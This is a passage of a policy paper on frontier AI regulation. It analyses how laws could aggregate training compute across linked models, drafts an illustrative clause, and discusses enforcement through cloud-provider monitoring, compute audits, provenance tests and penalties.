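A law needs a rule for adding models together only if its threshold applies to models. If a developer's duties depended on the developer's size, it could not avoid them by replacing one large model with four specialized ones. Before drafting an aggregation clause, legislators therefore have to decide whether to regulate models or developers.

### Regulating the developer instead

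Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers, regardless of which models they train. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Part of their case is that small models can be powerful. OpenAI's o3-mini, which probably needed less than 10^26 FLOP, matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and programming only a few months after o1 came out. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. Another of their examples is a company that has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Together, the two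 could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

Under their approach, the developer would report at regular intervals on dangerous new capabilities in any of its models or systems, so nobody would have to decide where one model ends and another begins. A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year would have the same duties whether it had one large model or four specialized ones.

A spending threshold this high excludes some companies that a compute threshold covers. The follower in the earlier example, which planned a model above California's threshold, would probably never spend $1 billion on research in a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier.

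The laboratory could also divide itself into four companies that spend $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law can already deal with this. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company that is separate only on paper, or pool the assets of related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer, and banking law has tests of common control. They add that only five to ten American companies develop frontier AI, so a split made in bad faith would be obvious. Their argument is convincing for subsidiaries with one owner, but less so for five independent companies whose models work together, because these doctrines mostly depend on shared ownership or management.

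The period over which a test counts spending also matters. A company that spends $900 million every year would never reach a threshold of $1 billion a year. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute (Ball, 2025), instead adds up 36 months of spending by the developer and its affiliates. The same company's total would then be $2.7 billion, well above the threshold.

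The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer must publish reports on its new models, large ones also need a yearly audit, and very large ones must hire a licensed outside verifier. But a company without a frontier model is in none of these tiers. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, even a large frontier developer needs a safety framework only for its frontier models, so it could leave out four smaller specialist models. The government's emergency power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models. Because the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on the same subjects, a state probably could not close the gap with an aggregation clause.

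Ball's draft handles this better because a developer above the spending threshold must say which models and training runs its safety framework covers and explain why it leaves any out.

### Capability tests, designation and small companies

Legislators could also keep regulating models but stop relying on compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes four kinds of threshold, including those based on a model's development cost, benchmark performance and number of commercial users.

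California almost adopted a capability threshold in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, a specialist trained in 2026 with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to a 2024 model trained with about 3.8 × 10^26. Each of the four specialists would therefore have been over the threshold, and splitting would not have avoided it. But the threshold would also have covered any 2026 model trained with more than 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $11 million, and this compute cutoff would keep falling.

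The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposes updating the definition of frontier AI as the technology advances, so that it continues to cover only the few most capable models. That would protect small companies. It would also help a developer who splits a model into specialized ones, because specialized models 12 to 18 months behind the leading models might never meet the definition.

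A drawback of both kinds of capability test is that developers generally can't measure what a model can do until they have trained it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

A regulator with the power of designation could wait to see which groups of models turn out to be dangerous. In the United States, the law would have to grant that power explicitly. The LawAI paper gives the example of the Department of Energy, which interpreted "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer in this way. Without express authority, an agency that interpreted "frontier model" to include a group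 of models could easily lose in court.

Any broad definition also draws complaints that it will burden small companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill from Anthropic, writing that its threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the same draft too weak, partly because the government would need a court order to block a dangerous model. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act respond to the complaint about small companies by pointing to the act's spending tiers. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it applies to a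 handful of companies and not to start-ups.

An aggregation clause can only increase the number of companies a law covers, so the complaint applies more strongly to it. The effect would be small at California's threshold, because few small companies can spend the $70 million on training needed to reach it. Reaching the EU's threshold takes only about $7 million.

### Choosing the links

Four kinds of link could justify counting several models as one: common control of their developers, shared training, joint operation and joint sale.

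Common control is the easiest to check, but it doesn't show whether the models are related. Legislators would have to decide how much control is enough. The router company in the last section escaped the EU's merger test by reducing a stake from 60% to 50%. Ball's draft sets the threshold at 25% of the votes and also counts any other "controlling influence", so the company would have to sell much more. But the lower threshold would also put two rival developers under common control if one investor held 25% of each. Foreign subsidiaries should count as well. The Atlantic Council mentions reports that Anthropic acted against distillation of its models by China-based users working through subsidiaries in Singapore.

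Shared training is a better sign that models resemble each other. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest that policymakers might regulate "model families" descended from one base, though they leave the details open. But a test based on shared training would group the models of two strangers who had each fine-tuned the same free model. Shared training is more useful for working out how much compute went into a group than for deciding which models belong to it.

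Joint operation, in which software chooses among models or divides tasks among them, is closest to the concern about splitting. If the four specialists never work together, they are just four smaller models. But a test based only on joint operation would cover anyone who connects two models with a few lines of code.

Joint sale is the weakest of the four grounds for aggregating models, because a subscription might include a chatbot, a transcription model and an image generator that never exchange anything. Joint sale matters mainly when a developer sells models for customers to combine, perhaps with a router included.

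If any one link were enough, nearly every AI company would have linked models. If the law required all four, the original specialist models would not count as linked, because the developer trained each from scratch. Requiring any two would still cover the subscription, which combines common control with joint sale. A better rule would always require that a developer or its partner operate the models together, or that the models be supplied for that purpose. It would also require either common control or an agreement between the developers. An outsider's router would not count, because otherwise any customer could link a developer's models without the developer's knowledge.

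The agreement criterion is meant to cover independent companies. If four companies each contracted with a fifth to provide a specialist model for its router, their models would be linked even if none of the companies owned shares in another. The models would not be linked if the fifth company only bought access on the terms open to every customer.

A test based on joint operation also needs no time limit on training for the linked models themselves, because it counts models that work together regardless of when the developer trained them. Under a two-year window like the one in merger law, a developer could avoid aggregation by waiting to train the next specialist. A joint-operation test needs only a short look-back period, say 12 months, so that a developer can't avoid aggregation by switching off the router on the day of the count.

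### Counting each training step once

The total for a group should be the sum of all training steps that feed any linked model, with each step counted once:

aggregate compute = Σ c(s), over every step s that feeds at least one linked model

where c(s) is the compute used in step s. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, makes three copies and trains each copy with another 2 × 10^25. The aggregate is

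5 × 10^25 + 3 × (2 × 10^25) = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Each finished specialist took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, including the base model's training, so adding the three together gives 2.1 × 10^26 but counts the base three times. Both this total and the correct one are above California's threshold. If each copy had received only 1 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, however, the correct total would be 8 × 10^25, while adding the finished models would give 1.8 × 10^26. The developer would then be treated as having a frontier model despite using less compute in total than the threshold for a single model.

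The test should define "feed" to cover the training that set a model's parameters, including any it inherited, and the generation of private training data. Distillation is a harder case. The European Commission leaves out the training of the teacher model, but Casper and colleagues would count it. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of the stronger model they had distilled it from.

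Counting the teacher model's compute can determine whether the total crosses a threshold. If a developer trains a teacher with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and distils four specialists from it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, the aggregate is 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP with the teacher and 1.6 × 10^25 without it. The case for counting the teacher is strong when the same developer trained it and the specialists. If the developer bought the teacher's answers from someone else, it could count only the compute used to generate those answers, and Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate.

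A time limit is useful here because each generation of models may help to train the next. If a developer spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a new model every year and used the previous model as its teacher, the total would reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP by the fourth model. Ignoring teachers trained more than 24 months earlier would keep the total at 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Casper and colleagues would go further and count every part of a project, including discarded training runs, because developers could otherwise move work into whatever the law exempts. But discarded runs add little to what the finished models can do, and a developer may not know which project a failed experiment belonged to. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise an even harder case, in which one model discovers a better design that the developer then uses for another. The definition here would not count the first model's training, because it contributed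 an idea rather than parameters or data.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, so they would object to an aggregation test. Their argument that fine-tuning adds little compute is weaker now that industry estimates, cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan, put all training after pre-training at 10% to 20% of the compute. They also object that developers repeat fine-tuning too often to keep measuring it, and that scaling laws describe only the effect of pre-training. The scaling-law objection is more serious, because no scaling law relates the combined compute of separate models to what they can do together. The total also omits the compute models use to answer requests, and *Beyond Training* notes that even a detailed defence of the EU's threshold leaves this problem open.

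### The duties and how to escape them

Because the total is such a rough guide, exceeding the threshold should create only a presumption that the group is a frontier model. Heim and Koessler similarly think a developer should be able to drop compute-based precautions that prove unnecessary. The EU already lets a developer whose model exceeds its threshold argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

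The developer should have to show that a group of specialist models can do nothing more dangerous than its most capable member can do alone. If the group were compared with the leading models instead, specialists a year behind those models could often pass, however much they gained from working together. If four specialists together solve 30 of 100 difficult biology problems and the biology model solves 29 by itself, combining them has made little difference. The single model should get as much computation as the group, since extra computation would help it too.

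This reverses the incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. A developer would have the duties of a frontier developer until it tested the group, so it would have a reason to test. It would also have a reason to test badly, so the regulator would need the right to repeat the tests.

The duties should normally fall on the company that operates the models together, because it decides how they interact and can test the result. If customers combine the models, the supplier should have the duties. A company that routes requests among models licensed from other developers cannot secure parameters stored on those developers' computers, so the developers would at least have to give it information. The routing company might also have to require security in its contracts with them.

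A purpose test can serve as a backstop for arrangements nobody foresaw, provided it applies only to developers that actually divided their work.

The test should not count models that add very little training compute. A developer might sell 600 versions of a base model, each adapted to one customer with 10^23 FLOP. Together the adaptations use 6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to bring a base of 5 × 10^25 over California's threshold. Exempting any model that adds less than 10^24 FLOP would exclude them from the total. The exemption would be hard to abuse, because a developer with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP would have to train more than 240 separate models, each with more than twice the reducible loss of a single large one. Fifty variants of a base just below the threshold would also be exempt, but each would have only about 1% more training than the base.

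Openly available models from other developers should be exempt too. Casper and colleagues reason that these models add nothing to what is already available, since anyone can download them. They suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the past six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

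Legislators who worry about burdening small companies could add a minimum training cost to the test. The final version of SB 1047 required training costs of more than $100 million as well as more than 10^26 FLOP. At today's estimated prices, the four specialists would cost $168 million and remain above such a minimum, while the group of three with a shared base would cost $77 million and fall below it.

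### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's own and does not come from any bill. It assumes California's threshold and its existing definitions of a foundation model and a frontier developer.

> **Linked models**
>
> (1) Two or more foundation models are linked if, at any time in the past 12 months,
>
> (a) either
>
> (i) a developer of one of them, its affiliate, or a company that had agreed with a developer to combine them ran a product or service that chose among them or divided tasks among them; or
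>
> (ii) a developer supplied them for that use; and
>
> (b) one person and its affiliates developed them, or their developers agreed to develop or supply them for that use.
>
> (2) Linked models are presumed to be one frontier model if their aggregate compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Aggregate compute is the compute used in all training steps that fed any linked model, including the training of a teacher model by the same developers, with each step counted once.
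>
> (3) Aggregate compute excludes
>
> (a) a model that adds less than 10^24 operations to the total;
>
> (b) a model that another is replacing, for up to six months;
>
> (c) models and data that an unaffiliated developer has made openly available; and
>
> (d) a teacher model that is not itself linked, if its training ended more than 24 months before training of the newest linked model began.
>
> (4) Whoever operates linked models together has the duties of a frontier developer. If customers combine them, the developer that supplies them has those duties. Other developers of linked models must provide the information needed to comply.
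>
> (5) The presumption ends if the person with those duties shows that the linked models together can do nothing more dangerous than the most capable of them can do alone with the same computation.
>
> (6) The regulator may treat models as linked if one of a developer's main purposes in dividing the work on them was to avoid this law.

Existing drafts differ in what they add together. Ball's draft requires a document on model behaviour from developers with 25 million monthly users, and it counts users across "substantially similar offerings" and across affiliates. Two chatbots with 15 million users each would count together. But similarity is the wrong test for splitting, because different models, such as one for programming and one for biology, can be the most useful together. For affiliates, SB 53 combines only revenue, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency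 in Frontier AI Act*. Casper and colleagues' definition of "developer" is closer to paragraph (1)(b) because it includes several legal entities in a formal partnership.

The figures would need regular review. American export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its speed, and the LawAI paper recounts how ordinary computers kept becoming fast enough to meet the definition. In comments to California's working group on frontier AI, LawAI recommends periodic reviews by a capable body and a clause stating the law's purpose. The clause would be particularly helpful here. If it stated that the law was meant to cover models that become dangerous in combination, a developer could hardly argue that legislators had deliberately left out groups of models. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years, though officials could only raise them.

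### Six cases

**The four specialists** are linked because one company trained them from scratch and operates the router. Their total is 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the company has the duties of a frontier developer unless it can rebut the presumption. It could try to avoid these duties by closing the router and selling access to each model separately. If an unrelated company then built a router without any special agreement, only the purpose test might apply.

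In the shared-base family, the base and its three specialists total 1.1 × 10^26, so the clause applies if they work together. If the developer sells them to different customers as separate products, they are not linked, and each stays below the threshold at 7 × 10^25. That seems right for abilities that come from combining models, but less satisfactory for a flaw in the base, which all three would inherit.

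**Twenty unrelated narrow models.** A company owns twenty models for tasks such as transcription and weather forecasting, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the test would not add their compute together because the models neither work together nor count as foundation models. The result would be the same if one phone assistant used them all. However, a narrow model can be the dangerous part of a combination, such as a protein design model that a general assistant can operate. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

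Suppose two subsidiaries of the same group each train a general model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and one model passes difficult programming tasks to the other. Under the clause, the models are linked, so their training compute is added together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the subsidiaries instead sold competing products that never interacted, the clause would not apply until somebody in the group connected the models. By then, one subsidiary might already have published its model's parameters.

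**Successive generations.** A company trains a new model every year, using the previous one as its teacher, and keeps that older model behind the router for easy questions. The total includes the compute for three models, the two in use and the older one's teacher. If each took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the total is 9 × 10^25. If each took 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the clause applies, even though last year's model probably adds nothing to what the new one can do. The company should be able to rebut the presumption, but it would have to pay for the tests.

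**A third party with open models.** A start-up downloads four models from four unrelated companies, each trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and writes a router. Training the four models took 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total. They are not linked, because the developers have no common owner and never agreed to this use. The product might still be as capable as the one in the first case.

| Case | Where the clause goes wrong | Possible repair | Cost of the repair |
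|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | Too narrow if an outsider supplies the router | Link a developer's models whenever customers commonly use them together | The developer has to monitor customers and answer for products it didn't build |
| Shared-base family | Too narrow for flaws in a base whose versions are sold separately | Link all models from one base | Developers test combinations that nobody uses |
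| Twenty narrow models | Too narrow if a narrow model supplies a dangerous skill | Count biological models above 10^23 FLOP | Duties could reach groups whose biological model cost only about $70,000 to train |
| Two subsidiaries | Too late if parameters are public before the models work together | Require notice when a group's separate models pass the threshold in total | Companies with unrelated models file notices too |
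| Successive generations | Too broad when an old model handles only easy work | Exempt older generations permanently | A developer can label a useful specialist an older generation |
| Third party with open models | Too narrow if the combination is dangerous | Drop the need for common control or an agreement | Small software makers must trace compute they never paid for |

Letting the regulator designate particular groups of models would be a less burdensome fix for the first and last cases. The regulator could examine the few combinations that appeared dangerous and leave other software makers alone. But it would act only after someone had built the product, and in the last case anyone could download the same four models and build it again. For the two subsidiaries, a short notice with no testing duties would impose little burden and would reach the regulator before the corporate group connected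 its models.

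## Detecting linked models and enforcing the rule

A company that sells four specialist models as one assistant advertises the link, so a regulator can find it with little investigation. Links are harder to detect when a developer hides them, for example by spreading one training run over several cloud accounts, or by denying that its models share a base model or that a partner agreed to supply them. Cloud providers' records could expose the hidden run, but evidence of a shared base model or a supply agreement has to come from the developer's own records, its staff or tests on the models.

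### What cloud providers would record

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers detect split training runs using data they mostly collect already. A provider knows how many chips a customer has booked and for how long, how fast the servers exchange data, how much data enters and leaves, and how much electricity the job uses. It would not look at the customer's code or training data. Providers would verify each customer's identity and report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using an identification number instead of a name.

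The provider first decides whether a job could be training. If the customer declares that it is, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with fixed limits: total operations, operations per second, and the connection speed between servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training". For a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist would set the limit for total operations at 10^24, low enough to catch the pieces of a larger run. A customer could add fake activity to disguise a job, but that can't reduce the number of operations the training needs.

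The provider then looks through all of one customer's possible training jobs for combinations that could be a single run. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, but adds up jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or the average speed reaches the limit, the customer is due for an inspection.

### Ten jobs in a row

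Suppose a developer covered by California's threshold runs ten jobs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one after another, for 30 days each. Each job is a fifth of the threshold but 20 times the 10^24 limit, so the provider marks it as possible training. The total reaches 10^26 with the fifth job, which is enough for an inspection, and 2 × 10^26 with the tenth. The developer could instead give two jobs to each of five providers, so that none saw more than 4 × 10^25, but the central body would still get the full total if all five used the same customer number.

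The speed limit would catch the developer sooner. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that training a frontier model under it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be outdated. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 1.06 × 10^18 a second. Each of the ten jobs runs at 7.7 × 10^18, so the first would already lead to an inspection. But any job that used more than about 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed, even for a day, would also lead to one, because reaching either limit is enough. Requiring a customer to reach both limits would spare most of those customers and still catch the developer at the fifth job.

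The algorithm as written also has a gap, because its input lists only the jobs a customer is running or has booked. A customer who booked each job only after the last had finished would never have more than one on the list. To close the gap, providers would have to keep finished jobs on the list, perhaps for 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend on training.

Seferis and Fist support this method with analysis and report no field test. They point out that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training, so nobody knows how many false alarms the method would raise. They consider unnecessary inspections tolerable because few companies can afford to train at this scale. The method also depends on the provider being independent of the customer, but Google and Meta train models in their own data centres and would be reporting on themselves.

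### Unrelated jobs and independent models

The algorithm adds up the compute of successive jobs even if the jobs have no connection, so a customer who trained two unrelated models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP one after the other would face an inspection. An inspector could quickly determine whether the jobs were linked by checking whether the second started from the first model's parameters or used its output.

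The opposite error, missing models that are linked, is more serious. If a developer trains its four specialists from scratch at the same time, the jobs exchange no data, and the algorithm counts each separately at 6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer trained them one after another, the total would pass the threshold with the second, although the models and the product would be identical. The speed limit might still trigger an inspection, since training a specialist in 90 days also takes 7.7 × 10^18 operations a second. But the inspector would find four separate models, each below the threshold, because the developer connects them only after training and the records of training jobs would not show that.

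Seferis and Fist acknowledge this gap for a related design, in which a developer trains the experts of a mixture-of-experts model independently and then combines them with some fine-tuning, but they doubt it would work at the frontier. Even if they are right, a developer could still run four models behind a router, because that design doesn't require merging them.

### Training across many small sites

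A developer that wanted to hide could also avoid cloud providers and spread its own chips across many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer whose sites each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s and communicate over a 100-megabit internet connection.

| Training compute, after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre |
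|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The values in the last column are lower than those in the first because small sites have little memory. The developer therefore has to train a model that is too small for the compute available, which wastes much of the compute.

Hiding a run at the EU's threshold therefore looks affordable. At California's threshold, no sensible company would spend $3.8 billion to avoid publishing safety documents. The $3.8 billion estimate is also much less certain, because Rahman extrapolated the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. The largest published run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

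Even so, Covenant-72B is far larger than the models of up to 1 billion parameters that Seferis and Fist had in mind when they argued that split runs would exchange enough data to be noticed. In Rahman's 10^25 configuration, the sites exchange updates only once every 19 steps and compress them about 150-fold, which together would cut the traffic almost 3,000-fold. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little and prefers a registry of chips, short-notice inspections, audits of suspicious purchases, and rewards for informants. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which would raise the cost of a secret 10^25 run by about half. Governments could register smaller clusters if necessary, but *The Closing Window* warns that this would make tracking more difficult and intrusive.

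### Identifying the customer

Adding up jobs by customer works only if providers know who the customer is. If five subsidiaries booked the ten jobs under five customer numbers, each would have a total of 4 × 10^25.

The United States has no general rule that requires cloud providers to identify their customers to help detect linked models. The Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule in January 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that it would have imposed identification, monitoring and reporting duties on American providers and their foreign resellers, partly under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not final. The rule concerned foreign customers, so it would not have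 helped California with a developer in San Francisco.

The 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* objects that an identification rule with a compute threshold shows people exactly how to avoid it. A customer need only keep its use of each facility below the threshold. The objection is strong if use is counted separately at each facility, but much weaker if providers combine their totals.

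Export controls have gone further. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its remote users. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes how the November rule adds up computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The limit equals about 760 H100s,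 which would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of their peak speed.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. Four centres that each provided a Chinese customer with 200 H100s would exceed the limit if the operator ran them together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether their sites might count as linked and whether to separate the computers that serve these customers. The rule shows that an American agency can write an aggregation test based on joint operation and ultimate ownership. But it measures chip capacity, not model training, and it would not identify four specialist models trained in California.

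### Compute accounts and audits

A company's own records could show much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing work so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI development. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research would also identify the code, the datasets and any further jobs that the work started. Entries for customer requests would name the model and record whether its output was later used in training. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the errors, and an independent auditor would check it.

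A regulator could use the same log to trace which training steps and teacher-model outputs contributed to which models. It could also look for requests that several models answered together. A request number shared by all the models involved would make this easier. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for such accounts, partly to stop companies from manipulating the totals or cutting safety work to keep them low.

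Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that the auditor has to check that the visible computers did what the company claims and that there are no hidden ones. Random checks help find false entries in the company's disclosure. If 5% of the entries were false, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to make such checks when the two sides do not trust each other, by tapping the network and repeating some of the computations.

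To find jobs that the company left out of its log, the auditor has to compare the total chip-hours logged with the total available from the company's chips, rather than just check the entries. A company with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If its log accounts for only 800 million, including idle time, the missing 76 million would be enough for a training run of about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed.

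Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough against a company that is trying to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For this company, 6% of a year's computing is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than any of the four specialists needed. An audit with that much error could get the company's overall use of computing roughly right but still miss a whole model. They write on the AI Futures Project's blog that they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

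Auditors may soon have better access. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, set no date for the auditors to finish, and concern safety in general rather than compute accounts. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

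### Testing whether one model derives from another

A developer could claim to have trained a specialist model from scratch when it had started from a large base model. In the earlier example with the smaller shared base, that lie would reduce the specialist's compute count from 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to 4.6 × 10^25.

Researchers can test such claims by comparing what two models write. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the same prompts and checked whether their answers agreed more often than those of unrelated models. They used more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. The test found 80–90% of the models derived from another model, and 90–95% of the models it identified were derived. In a similar sample with 100 derived models, a regulator would miss 10 to 20 of them and wrongly accuse the developers of about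 4 to 10 others. The test is accurate enough to justify questioning a developer, but not to justify a fine.

A regulator can detect linked models more reliably if it has access to their parameters. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the parameters of 21 open models, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. However, the test treats a student model that starts from its own random parameters as independent, even if it learned everything from a teacher model. The test would therefore miss distillation, one of the loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos examine.

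Neither test would link the four specialist models in the original example, because the developer trained them separately. The tests can show how much compute to count for a model, but they cannot show that a company runs several models together.

### Documents and informants

Investigators are most likely to find evidence of a hidden agreement or purpose in contracts, budget papers and messages. Lawyers' advice about the threshold might be the clearest evidence, but legal privilege will usually protect it, so investigators have to rely on what engineers and managers wrote.

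Informants are most useful when many people know the secret. Rahman notes that a developer with hundreds of hidden sites needs people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, any of whom could report it. But far fewer people know why a company chose to build four models instead of one. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so the reward would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk their career.

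SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if they work on critical safety risks at a frontier developer. A company whose specialist models all stay below the threshold is not a frontier developer, so its staff would have to rely on general employment law. An aggregation clause would extend SB 53's protection to them. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

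### Powers and penalties

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

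These powers mostly concern individual models. But if one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, Article 75 also lets the AI Office supervise the system. The Office could therefore examine a router together with the company's four specialist models, though it could not impose the systemic-risk duties on the combination. Article 75 would not apply if a different company ran the router.

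In California, only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a clause that made a small company a frontier developer would also need a penalty that covers that company. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither the RAISE Act nor the Illinois act is in force yet.

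*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law under which the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices and can verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its evaluation capacity. That capacity would matter even more for linked models, because the state would have to understand how they work together.

### Who should prove what

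The regulator should have to prove that models are linked, because a developer can hardly prove that it never made an agreement. Joint operation is often visible in the product, and most cases of common ownership appear in company registers. For agreements between independent companies, the regulator needs the power to demand contracts and router logs as soon as it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. An alert from a cloud provider should be enough to justify such a demand, but not a penalty. The IRS, for example, seized money from lawful businesses because it treated a pattern of deposits as proof.

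The developer should have to account for the compute, since it has the records. If it refuses, the regulator could make its own estimate from the number of chips or the size of the models, and use that figure until the developer corrects it. An estimate from chip-hours alone is imprecise because it depends on how close to peak speed the chips ran. A run of 70 million H100-hours amounts to about 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed, but 8.7 × 10^25 at 35% and 1.1 × 10^26 at 45%.

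The developer should also have to rebut the presumption once the total is over the threshold, much as the AI Act requires well-founded reasons from providers who want an exemption. Testing may be expensive for a small company, so the regulator could run the first test when the total is only slightly above the threshold.

To fine a developer for deliberate avoidance, the regulator should have to prove that avoidance was the purpose, as the government does in banking cases, because the developer is being accused of wrongdoing and not just asked to test a product.

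### Fines and treatment as one model

At current levels, fines alone would deter few developers. The follower in the earlier example has annual revenue of $600 million and an assumed compliance cost of $10 million a year, so hiding the link between its models for three years would save it $30 million. If it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $120 million to cancel the expected gain. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and a fine of 3% of the company's revenue would be $18 million.

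A better remedy is to treat the models as one from the date of the decision, as Britain's VAT rule does with divided businesses, because the developer then has to do the testing and security work it avoided. The regulator could allow perhaps 90 days for the tests and let the developer keep selling the specialist models separately meanwhile. If it saw signs of serious danger, the regulator could order the developer to switch off the router until the tests were complete.

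Regulators should fine only developers that hide jobs, submit false records of their compute use or ignore a decision. Fines should take account of how much the developer saved by breaking the rule, because a fixed maximum soon becomes a small expense for a large company. A fine cannot undo the publication of a model's parameters, so the duty to give notice has to begin before release.

### Rulings in advance

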